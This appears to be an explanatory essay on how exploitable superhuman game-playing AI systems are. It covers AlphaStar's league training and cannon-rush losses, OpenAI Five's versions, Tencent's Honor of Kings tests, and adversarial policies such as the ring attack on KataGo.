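The ladder opponents did not know whom they were playing, so they could not set out to exploit AlphaStar as the Arena teams exploited OpenAI Five. Most of them probably used a strategy they would have tried against anyone. Liu doesn't record whether any of them met AlphaStar twice. The early-building attacks came from different players and hit three different agents, so they show a recurring weakness, but nobody tested whether one player could win repeatedly with the same attack.

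Liu goes further and calls AlphaStar easy to exploit. That might have been true for someone who had studied the agents, but it was not for someone playing a single game against unfamiliar ones, since even Grandmasters lost more often than they won. In 28 of its 30 games, the Zerg agent expanded early and then attacked with Ravagers, units that fire at long range. An opponent who expected this could have prepared for it. The agent was also especially bad at stopping attacks on its first expansion.

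In a comment published by DeepMind in October 2019, MaNa said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. The following month, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, queued to play it. They knew they were playing AlphaStar, so their games could have been a better test than those on the ladder. *Take That, Humans!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as lining up to be beaten but gives no scores.

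## Did AlphaStar's league find its weaknesses before people did?

AlphaStar's league exposed many weaknesses in its own agents, and training fixed them before anyone on the ladder could exploit them. But the league missed some. Attacks with early buildings often beat AlphaStar on the ladder, even though DeepMind had tested the agents' robustness against one such attack, the cannon rush.

### Why self-play can go in circles

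DeepMind illustrates the rock-paper-scissors cycle with three Protoss units from StarCraft II. Immortals beat Stalkers but lose to Void Rays, because Immortals can't shoot air units. Stalkers can shoot Void Rays down. An agent that trains only against itself might therefore go from Stalkers to Immortals to Void Rays and back to Stalkers.

Self-play also favours strategies that are easy to improve. A strategy that needs long practice loses at first, so the agent drops it and then gets little practice playing against it.

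An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past copies with equal probability. If each new copy is a best response to the earlier ones, the mixture of copies approaches perfect play in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Vinyals and colleagues point out that, in practice, the agent wastes many games on old copies it almost always beats. They add that it can also ignore a rare strategy that beats it badly, because losing to one opponent in several hundred hardly lowers its average result.

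### The three roles

The league trained 12 agents at once, four for each race. All started from a policy that imitated human games. The league regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, called players, as opponents for later training. It had created almost 900 players by the end of the 44 days.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
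| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or sometimes their past copies if it wins under 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

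The main agents are the ones DeepMind entered on the ladder. They never start over, so they can build on everything they have learned, and the 15% of games against forgotten opponents helps them keep it.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses only in the main agents. If one succeeds, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the main agents must learn to beat it. Each new attempt starts again from the imitation policy, which encourages it to try something different but leaves it little time to catch up with a main agent that has trained for weeks. In *TStarBot-X*, a study of a smaller league built at the Chinese company Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated that 4 billion steps took AlphaStar about 24 hours.

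League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies may have obvious weaknesses, but no main exploiter trains against the league exploiters, so the league exploiters can specialise.

Each exploiter is in effect searching for a best response and, like a human challenger, may miss a weakness that exists.

### How the league picked opponents

The league replaced the equal chances of fictitious self-play with prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how often they win. For a learning agent A and a set of frozen players,

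chance that A plays B = f(A's win rate against B) / (sum of f(A's win rate against C) over all players C)

The usual choice for f is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is A's win rate against an opponent and p is a positive number. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little.

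Suppose A can play an old copy of itself, a recent copy, or an exploiter that specialises in rushes:

| Opponent | A's win rate | Share with equal chances | Share with (1 − x) | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| Recent copy | 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| Rush specialist | 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

With the weighting (1 − x)², A plays the specialist in 71% of these games. Once A beats it 90% of the time, that share falls to about 4%. If A later forgets how to stop the rush, the share rises again.

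The difference is larger in a big league. If A beat each of 500 old copies 90% of the time and one specialist 20% of the time, it would play the specialist in one game out of 501 with equal chances, but in about 11% of games with (1 − x)².

OpenAI Five chose its past opponents in a similar way. AlphaStar's exploiters made its pool of opponents more varied, but the formula can still pick only attacks that some agent in the league has learned.

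### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss playing only against Protoss. They limited training to 10 billion steps, about two days at AlphaStar's normal speed. The ratings below come from games against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

The first comparison used main agents only and varied how they chose opponents:

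| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced an agent almost as strong as one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But its win rate against whichever past version gave it the most trouble averaged only 46% over training, a sign of forgetting that anyone looking only at the ratings would have missed. Training only against past versions reduced the forgetting but made progress much slower. The mixture kept most of the benefits of both methods.

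The second comparison added the exploiters:

| League | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The main exploiters added 153 points and the league exploiters another 131, for a total of 284. By the researchers' formula, a lead of that size means winning roughly 70% of games.

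Relative population performance is closer to a worst-case test. It is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using the mixture of its agents that does best against the other's best mixture. A league with a serious weakness scores badly if the other league contains an agent that can exploit it. The large improvement is good evidence that exploiters made the league more robust against other agents, but a strategy that only people use cannot affect this score.

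The full league also seems to have kept its main agents from cycling through the same strategies. The researchers counted groups of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found about 3,000,000 such groups that included an exploiter, but only about 200 with only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### What the human replays were for

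AlphaStar used human games in three ways. First, a network for each race learned to imitate human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 replays, all by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained each network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR.

The second was a reward for following human build orders. For many training games, the league sampled a replay and took its first 20 units and buildings, along with a summary of everything the player made. A main agent could earn extra reward for staying close to them. The reward for the order used edit distance, the number of additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If the replay began with a pylon, a gateway and a forge, and the agent built a pylon and two gateways, the distance would be one. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, and on the ladder the agents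 had no build order to follow.

The third was a penalty that grew as an agent's action probabilities differed more from those of the imitation policy.

DeepMind used human data because random exploration would almost never find some good strategies. An agent that fights well with ground units gets worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance before the aircraft helped.

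The experiments support this. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in bot at 418. An agent trained only to imitate humans reached 936. One that started from that imitation policy and then trained without further human data reached 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the build orders as well raised it to 1,540.

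Liu accepts that human data improved AlphaStar's learning but argues that it also limited the search for new tactics. The build-order reward encourages an agent to copy people, and the penalty discourages it from straying far from human play. He points out that AlphaStar played much the same way in nearly every game. As Protoss, for example, it usually harassed its opponent with Adepts (ranged ground units) and then Oracles. He contrasts this with a professional who used six different tactics in six games of a tournament final.

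DeepMind's experiments do not settle this, because they lasted only about two days, and a penalty that helps an agent early in training could still hold it back after six weeks. Han and colleagues offer some support for Liu. They thought that keeping their main agent close to a weak imitation policy slowed its progress, so they added a penalty that kept its play early in each game close to that of its own copy from about 12 hours before. The agent then improved much faster. But they considered the original penalty a natural choice for AlphaStar, whose imitation policy was stronger.

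*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence against the strongest form of Liu's argument. It describes a StarCraft II agent that trained with similar rewards and penalties but still used an unusual strategy to beat a professional. The agent built a large force of Vikings, aircraft that can transform into walking machines, and fought with them on the ground. People seldom used this strategy, but some players adopted it afterwards.

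Too much human data probably didn't cause the cannon-rush losses. Cannon rushes are a human strategy, so the agents probably needed more practice against the strategies people use.

### Why did cannon rushes still work?

DeepMind tested its agents against a cannon rush. It trained 17 validation agents, each to follow a chosen strategy, and kept them out of the league. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents beat more of these strategies as training went on. But the threshold for beating a strategy was 80 wins in 160 games, so an agent could lose nearly half its games and still meet it. The validation agents may also have played the rush worse than a person would, or without the enclosed cannon that beat AlphaStar on the ladder.

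One likely reason the league missed some weaknesses is that its exploiters became too weak to find them. Main exploiters did worse against the league as training continued, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters would also have done worse if the weaknesses remained and they could no longer find them.

Huang, Wu and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They then designed a league called ROA-Star, which made some exploiters follow particular build orders. Those exploiters kept pace with the main agent throughout training, even though this main agent was stronger than the one in the rebuilt AlphaStar league.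 This suggests that unguided exploiters miss weaknesses. But the rebuilt league trained for only ten days with far less computing power, so it may not have behaved exactly like the original.

Rushes are also hard to discover. Wang and colleagues found that their exploiters struggled to learn a good reaper rush, an early attack with fast Terran soldiers, when the only reward was for winning. A badly played rush loses, so the exploiter gets no reward for trying it. When the researchers also rewarded exploiters for following the right build order, the rush became much stronger, and the main agent learned to stop it, even when people played it. They don't give the rush's win rates before and after the change, but the mechanism would apply equally well to cannon rushes.

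Huang and colleagues themselves blame AlphaStar's poor scouting. To find out whether this mattered, they trained a version of their AlphaStar copy that predicted the opponent's hidden units and buildings and earned a reward for scouting that improved the prediction. Its win rate rose against all four specialist opponents they tried:

| Opponent's strategy | Without prediction and scouting reward | With both |
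|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine, which allows invisible soldiers | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with an early technology building | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

This is good evidence that better information helps against unusual strategies, but none of the four is a cannon rush. The researchers also made a video in which ROA-Star scouts and stops a professional's cannon rush. ROA-Star had better exploiters as well, so the video doesn't show which change was responsible.

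Liu offers two other explanations, both conjectures. He thinks more training might have reduced the problem with the altered cannon rush. He also suggests that agents learned not to scout because a worker sent across the map stops gathering resources. If few opponents in the league rushed, keeping that worker at home could have won the agent slightly more games on average but left it vulnerable to anyone who did rush. Nobody has published a test of either idea on AlphaStar.

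The evidence on exploiters is the most convincing because two teams independently found that giving exploiters specific strategies worked better. Poor scouting probably made the weakness worse. A direct test would be to train an exploiter on the enclosed cannon rush, add it to AlphaStar's league and see whether the main agent learns to stop it.

### Later leagues

Three later leagues used far less computing power than AlphaStar. Each trained for one race and mainly or entirely on one map, which also makes the game easier to learn.

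| System | Match-up | Human opponents | Games won and lost by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg | Two Masters and two Grandmasters | 35–1 |
| SCC, test matches during training | Terran against Terran | One Diamond player, one Master and two Grandmasters | 17–3 |
| SCC, live event in June 2020 | Terran against Terran | Professionals TIME and TooDming | 4–0 |
| ROA-Star | Protoss against Protoss | Professional herO | 3–2 |
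| ROA-Star, longer series | Protoss against Protoss | Professionals Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed | 32–28 |

The TStarBot-X team first tried a small copy of AlphaStar's league. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. AlphaStar's three agent roles alone are therefore not enough to produce varied play, at least with limited computing power.

Han and colleagues made the exploiters more varied by starting some of them from policies that imitated particular human strategies, such as attacking with workers. They also let exploiters continue from earlier ones that won between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent, so that a promising attack had more time to improve. They used hand-written rules to teach the main agent some basic responses. One rule made it build Overseers, which detect hidden units, after it saw Lurkers. AlphaStar's Protoss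 agent had lost a ladder game because it didn't make the equivalent response.

TStarBot-X got 24 of its 35 wins against two Masters who specialise in other races, and it played without a camera restriction, so the wins are less impressive than they look. The Grandmaster who won one game against it said that it was bad at multitasking and at dealing with opponents who multitasked. This resembles the trouble AlphaStar had with transport raids, but one win is not enough to show an exploit.

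SCC, from the Chinese company inspir.ai, used three main agents. New agents could branch off from a main agent, keep its skills and specialise in a chosen build order. The exploiters learned the reaper rush this way. SCC won all its matches against people, as Wang and colleagues write, but it lost one of five games to a Master and two of five to a Grandmaster.

The researchers sometimes asked the human players to try trick strategies, and they report that SCC reacted well, but they do not give separate results for those games. They also picked one of the main agents at random for each test game, so a player who found a weakness in one might face a different agent next. SCC had no fixed limit on its action rate, which averaged around 400 actions a minute late in training. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top players, but Huang and colleagues say it far exceeds human speed. Because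 of the random selection and the unlimited action rate, SCC's wins are weak evidence of whether people could exploit a single agent with human-like controls.

ROA-Star is a much better test. It limited the agent's actions and used two kinds of guided exploiter. One started from the main agent and refined build orders that already won often, to find errors in detailed play. The other started from the imitation policy and learned build orders that the main agent could not yet carry out properly.

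Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with their AlphaStar copy after ten days of training, using opponents from both leagues. The copy won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. In a shorter experiment with five main agents, each trained for five days, the guided exploiters and the opponent prediction each raised the win rate against the toughest opponent from 6% to about 20%, and together they raised it to 50%. The two changes seem to fix different weaknesses. All the opponents were computer agents, and a person might beat the main agents more often than they did.

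Three professionals then played 20 games each against ROA-Star, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar never faced a test like this. Cyan lost 8–12, while Jieshi and MacSed both tied 10–10. The researchers conclude that none of the players found a strategy that could consistently beat the agent.

The order of the games makes this less reassuring, because ROA-Star's win rate fell during each series as the professionals learned more about it. It won a best-of-five match against each of them. Jieshi and MacSed finished level with it, so if those matches were the opening games, both players must have won more than half of the games that followed. They may have found a weakness late in the series, or they may have become used to an unfamiliar opponent. Twenty games are too few to tell which, but they make an easy, reliable exploit unlikely.

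Two more recent StarCraft II papers, *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) and *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), test agents based on language models against the game's built-in bots, and the first also has the agents play one another. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write complete programs that play StarCraft II. Three programs written by GPT-6-astra each played 16 games against the strongest built-in bot, which cheats, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them.

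None of these experiments included human opponents, and beating the built-in bots is a much easier test. SCC beat the strongest bot that doesn't cheat in 97% of games after imitation alone, before its league training began.

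## Did more training make the bots harder to exploit?

OpenAI Five lost both its matches at The International in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later. OpenAI attributes the change to an eightfold increase in training compute, the total calculation used to train a network. The system became much stronger, but it is less clear whether it also became harder to exploit, because neither OpenAI nor DeepMind gave people the same chance to attack an earlier and a later version of its system.

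### Old and new versions of OpenAI Five

By April 2019 OpenAI Five had used about 800 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day. Training a single network already took up most of the project's computing power in August 2018, so OpenAI increased the total compute by training for longer. OpenAI Five's self-play experience grew from about 10,000 years to 45,000.

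The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison favoured the newer version. Valve's patches change Dota 2's rules, heroes and items, and these games used the latest patch. The August version had trained on an older patch, so it was playing a slightly unfamiliar game. OpenAI had no other way to compare agents from different patches.

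Berner and colleagues warn of the same bias in their graph of the system's progress. They rated every earlier version in the final form of the game, which those versions had never trained in. They think this bias contributes to the bend in the curve at around 600 petaflop/s-days, when OpenAI installed a major patch and let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero.

The 99.9% figure therefore exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount. Results against people confirm that the improvement was large, since the system lost five of its eight games against strong teams in August 2018 and won all 12 listed games afterwards. But besides increasing compute, OpenAI changed the network, its inputs and its planning horizon during those months.

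### A stronger bot for a fifth of the compute

After the Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch. OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty rounds of "surgery", in which engineers changed the network or the game and carried over what the network had already learned. Rerun needed no surgery because it used the final network design and game version from the start.

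Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of OpenAI Five's total, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Repeated surgery seems to have kept OpenAI Five below the level a fresh agent could reach. Total compute is an unreliable guide even to strength, although Rerun benefited from what the engineers had learned during the longer run.

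Rerun may also have benefited a little from training on the final patch throughout, whereas OpenAI Five switched to it only eight days before the OG match.

Rerun learned with the final training setup, so it probably had the same hand-written scripts and the same kind of practice opponents as OpenAI Five. It may also have had the same trouble with invisible heroes and undefended bases. Rerun never played against the public, so the team that won ten games in a row in the Arena had no chance to test this.

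### AlphaStar's three versions

DeepMind's ladder test is a better comparison in one respect, because all three versions of AlphaStar played people. Their rankings rose from the imitation-only version to the ones with 27 and 44 days in the league. Vinyals and colleagues also give ratings by race for the first and last versions:

| AlphaStar's race | Imitation only (MMR) | After 44 days in the league (MMR) | Gain |
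|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

Under Blizzard's rating model, even the final agent with the smallest of these gains would beat its predecessor in more than 99.9% of games. But opponents who attacked the final agents with early buildings won 14 of the 18 games that Liu describes.

The ratings don't show whether the earlier versions were worse at stopping such attacks. Battle.net also gave each version opponents near its own level, so the imitation agents met much weaker attackers than the final agents did. Comparing the 27-day and 44-day versions would be fairer, since their opponents were probably closer in skill. Liu's count covers only the final version, but DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar's online games, so someone could count how often each version lost to early buildings.

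### What a win rate between versions measures

An older version is just one opponent, and usually a poor one for finding weaknesses. Suppose again that the payoff is the chance of winning, so that perfect play on both sides gives each side one half. The August version of OpenAI Five won 0.1% of its games against the April version. As a lower bound on the April version's exploitability, this gives

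0.001 − 0.5 = −0.499

The August version lost 99.9% of the time, so, leaving the patch aside, its exploitability was at least 0.499, almost the maximum of 0.5. The result gives no information about the April version's exploitability, which could be anywhere from zero, the minimum, to 0.5.

The same calculation with Rerun gives OpenAI Five an exploitability of at least 0.48, twice the 0.24 estimated from the ten-game streak. But Rerun probably won by being a better player rather than by using an exploit.

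Two versions that trained in the same way can also share a weakness. If a trick beats both the old and the new version 90% of the time, but neither version ever uses it, they could play a million games against each other without revealing it. Self-play makes this more likely, because a version that never encounters the trick in training gets no feedback on how to use it or defend against it.

According to OpenAI, the 11 August 2017 version of its one-on-one bot won 60% of its games against the previous day's version, which Sumail had called unbeatable. The engineers could not have predicted from such a result that people would beat the bot by leading creeps around the map.

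Vinyals and colleagues argue that in a game where strategies beat one another in a cycle, an agent that learns to maximise its average win rate may become easy to exploit.

### What a proper test would hold fixed

A proper test would compare several snapshots from a single training run, so that they differed only in training time. All would play on the same patch, with the same heroes or maps and the same limits on speed, and none would learn during the test.

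The players attacking each snapshot would also have to be equally good, and the simplest way to ensure this is to assign them at random. Each player would get the same number of games, the same time to study recordings and the same information about the system. Players could share tips only with others attacking the same snapshot. The researchers would then record how many players found a strategy that kept winning, how many games they needed to find it, and how often it won afterwards.

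Players should also try the strategies that beat the early snapshot against the later one. If a strategy stopped working, they would have to check whether the bot had learned to counter it or had become too strong for them to carry it out. Trying the strategy against strong human players would show whether it was an exploit or just good play.

OpenAI did not test the 2018 and 2019 versions under similar conditions. The 2018 version played a few strong teams for one to three games each, while the 2019 version played thousands of teams in Arena, some of them many times. If the August 2018 version had played in a similar event, it might have lost anywhere from 1% to 20% of its games.

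Even an Arena for each version might not have shown whether training made the bot harder to exploit. Only one of the 3,193 teams is known to have found a reliable method. If every team had a one-in-3,193 chance of finding one, a second crowd of the same size would find nothing about 37% of the time, even against an equally exploitable bot. Giving a smaller number of strong teams 50 games each would be more informative. Huang and colleagues did something similar by having three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star, but people tested only one version of it.

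Computer programs could do some of the attacking. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with very large groups of agents, estimates exploitability by training three attackers separately and keeping the best result. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability. A later snapshot might also look safer only because it is harder to train attackers against it, as may have happened with AlphaStar's exploiters.

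### Two readings of the record

Scale may have made exploits rare and hard to carry out, which is close to what Greg Brockman concluded after the Arena. The public needed far more skill and time to beat OpenAI Five in 2019 than to beat the one-on-one bot of 2017. But the bots played different forms of the game, and a visitor in 2017 could try an idea alone, which weakens the comparison.

Another reading is that more training made the bots stronger on average but left specific weaknesses in place. People escaped from OpenAI Five by turning invisible in August 2018, and the ten-win team still did so after the system had gained some 35,000 more years of experience. MaNa's transport raids worked against an AlphaStar agent with seven days of training, and similar raids worked against one with 44 days. These few cases show that a bot can improve enormously without losing a known weakness, though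 the scripts that bought OpenAI Five's items may explain part of its trouble with invisibility.

Both readings could be true, because more training could make a trick rarer and harder to carry out without teaching the bot to stop it. Suppose a trick wins 90% of the time once a team has survived the first twenty minutes, and a team that doesn't survive always loses. Against a weak bot, half of ordinary teams and nearly all expert teams might last that long, compared with perhaps 2% and 80% against a much stronger bot. Ordinary teams' win rate would drop from 45% to about 2%, while expert teams would still win 72% of their games.

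The readings predict different results from further training. If more training gradually removes exploits, a bot trained with another eight times the compute should learn to stop the ten-win team's method. If more training only raises the bot's average strength, a team good enough to stay alive should still win with that method.

There is some reason to expect the second outcome when a system keeps practising against the same kind of opponents. DeepMind found that agents with no limit on their action rate reached a rating of 1,392, compared with 1,540 for agents with the normal limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents' training may have gone more into precise unit control than into varied strategies. Extra training could likewise go into things the bot already does well.

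ROA-Star is the best evidence that the choice of opponents matters. With equal compute, it did far better against its toughest opponent than the copy of AlphaStar did. Its full training run also processed only about a quarter as many steps per agent as AlphaStar's, judging by the speeds and durations Huang and colleagues report.

Before the Arena, Irpan saw no reason why OpenAI Five couldn't beat any professional team with enough training time, but he still predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy". He based this prediction on what visitors had done to the 2017 bot. He acknowledged that the pattern might not repeat because a newer bot might be too good, like AlphaGo Master, a Go program that won all 60 of its games against professionals.

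The ten-win team proved his prediction largely right. The strategy worked reliably, though it was hardly cheap, since it took five well-coordinated players.

### Honor of Kings

Tencent later ran two public tests with Honor of Kings, a mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2, and the second was far larger than the Arena. Tencent's first system played one-on-one. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an event in Shanghai where ranked players could win a $600 phone by beating it. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) describes a five-on-five system that could play 40 heroes.

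| Test | Opponents | Games | Won by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one, 2019 | Five professionals | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| One-on-one, August 2019 | Ranked members of the public | 2,100 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Five-on-five, February to April 2020 | Professional teams | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Five-on-five, May 2020 | Top-ranked members of the public | 642,047 | 14,767 (2.3%) |

Both the Shanghai event and OpenAI's 2017 test offered the public a prize for beating a one-on-one bot, but people did far worse in Shanghai. That could mean Tencent's bot was harder to exploit. However, it played a different game and used eight heroes, so visitors who saw someone beat one hero couldn't necessarily use the same trick against another. Two of the bot's four losses came with the same hero, Sun Wukong, which is too few to suggest a pattern.

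The five-on-five test in May 2020 ran for five days to see whether the system could cope with varied strategies. Only players at about the game's highest rank could enter. They could play as often as they liked, choose from all 40 heroes and buy any items, and Tencent gave winners a title and in-game rewards. Human teams won about one game in 43, compared with one in 173 in the Arena. The stricter entry requirement could explain the difference.

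The paper's main text doesn't explain how people won those 14,767 games or describe any exploit. If someone had found a trick that any top player could copy, it would probably have spread within five days and pushed the human win rate well above 2.3%. A trick that only a few teams could carry out might have gone unnoticed, since a team that won 100 games out of 100 would have lowered the system's overall win rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. Finding such teams would require results for each team, like those on the Arena leaderboard.

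The professionals had ten weeks of matches, and Tencent encouraged them to try different team strategies, but they won only twice. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its games against professional teams. The larger choice of heroes in the later version may have given people more strategies to try, but the difference could easily be luck, since a team with the later version's loss rate would win 30 games in a row about 23% of the time.

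### Newer experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how exploitability changes with scale in a real-time game. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that small training runs in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, can predict the results of runs with up to a hundred times more compute. But it predicts only performance, and no opponent in its experiments was looking for the agent's weaknesses.

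The most direct evidence comes from Liar's Poker, a much simpler, turn-based bluffing game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the game by self-play. The researchers froze Solly at different stages of training and trained new opponents to exploit each one. In a small three-player version, these opponents earned about 1 point a round against Solly after 10,000 training steps. Winning every round with a successful bid would have earned them 2. They earned less and less against Solly at later stages of training.

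This comparison, which has no equivalent for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, supports the view that more self-play makes a bot harder to exploit. But the attackers used small networks, so they may have missed weaknesses that a more capable attacker would have found. Liar's Poker also has far fewer possible strategies than a real-time game, so self-play can cover them more easily.

Exploits remain easy to find in the real-time fighting game Street Fighter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 96% or 91% of the time against agents from one common training method, depending on the side the agent played. League training helped, but even with the better methods, it was difficult to produce agents that were hard to exploit. The experiment compared training methods, not amounts of training.

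More training against a known attack can also fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in several environments, including small StarCraft II maps. On one map, the researchers retrained the victim bots against three fixed attackers. The bots never settled on a good defence, and they became worse at their normal task even when they weren't under attack.

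## How do these exploits compare with those found in Go programs?

People found the weaknesses of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar by playing against them. In Go, researchers trained a program that found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public, and people then learned the exploit from the attacking program's games. Such an attacker is called an adversarial policy. It learns to beat one fixed opponent and is often weak against others.

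### An early attack on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned simple contests by self-play. OpenAI had published the robots' networks, so the researchers could play against them as often as they liked.

In one contest, a runner has to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers trained a new blocker against the same runner, for less than 3% as long as the runner had trained, and it won 86% of the time. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

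To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the attacker 99% of the time, although it lost to a normal blocker more often than before (78% instead of 47%). The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win reliably. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random were also outside the victim's training distribution, but they won less than 1% of the time. An attacker has to find a kind of odd behaviour that the victim handles badly, which may be why plans like rushing the 2017 Dota bot with a courier failed.

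Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These robots were much worse at their contests than people would be, so it was still possible that a very strong system would have no such weakness.

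### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

KataGo learned by self-play and also searches ahead before each move. Its "visits" measure how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang and colleagues, estimates that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

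The attacker could make only legal moves, but it had grey-box access, which meant it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply but could not see the network's weights. It started from random play and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

The first attacker found a trick with the end of the game, which comes when both players pass in turn. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stones scattered in its territory, and under the scoring rules KataGo then got no points for that territory. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained another attacker. That one discovered a much more serious weakness, which it exploited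 in three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, often while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. When the ring can no longer escape, the attacker fills its remaining liberties and captures it.

In one game the researchers analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began preparing the trap at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

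David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts a ring's liberties several times because information passes around the loop without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The ring would then look much safer than it is. This is still a hypothesis, but the researchers found that changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring could greatly change KataGo's evaluation, even when the change made almost no difference to the game.

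Searching further ahead helped KataGo only to a limited extent:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

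Training the attacker took about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about novice level.

The ring attack is a clearer exploit than anything known from Dota 2 or StarCraft II because it works repeatedly, depends on one kind of shape, and fails against beginners. If the two sides start about level, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. The rough lower bound for OpenAI Five was 0.24.

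### Winning without computer help

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without computer help during play. Pelrine ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*.

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*, a page of results from the research team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

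In one game Pelrine gave JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start and still won. Wang and colleagues point out that a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time, so greater skill can't explain the result.

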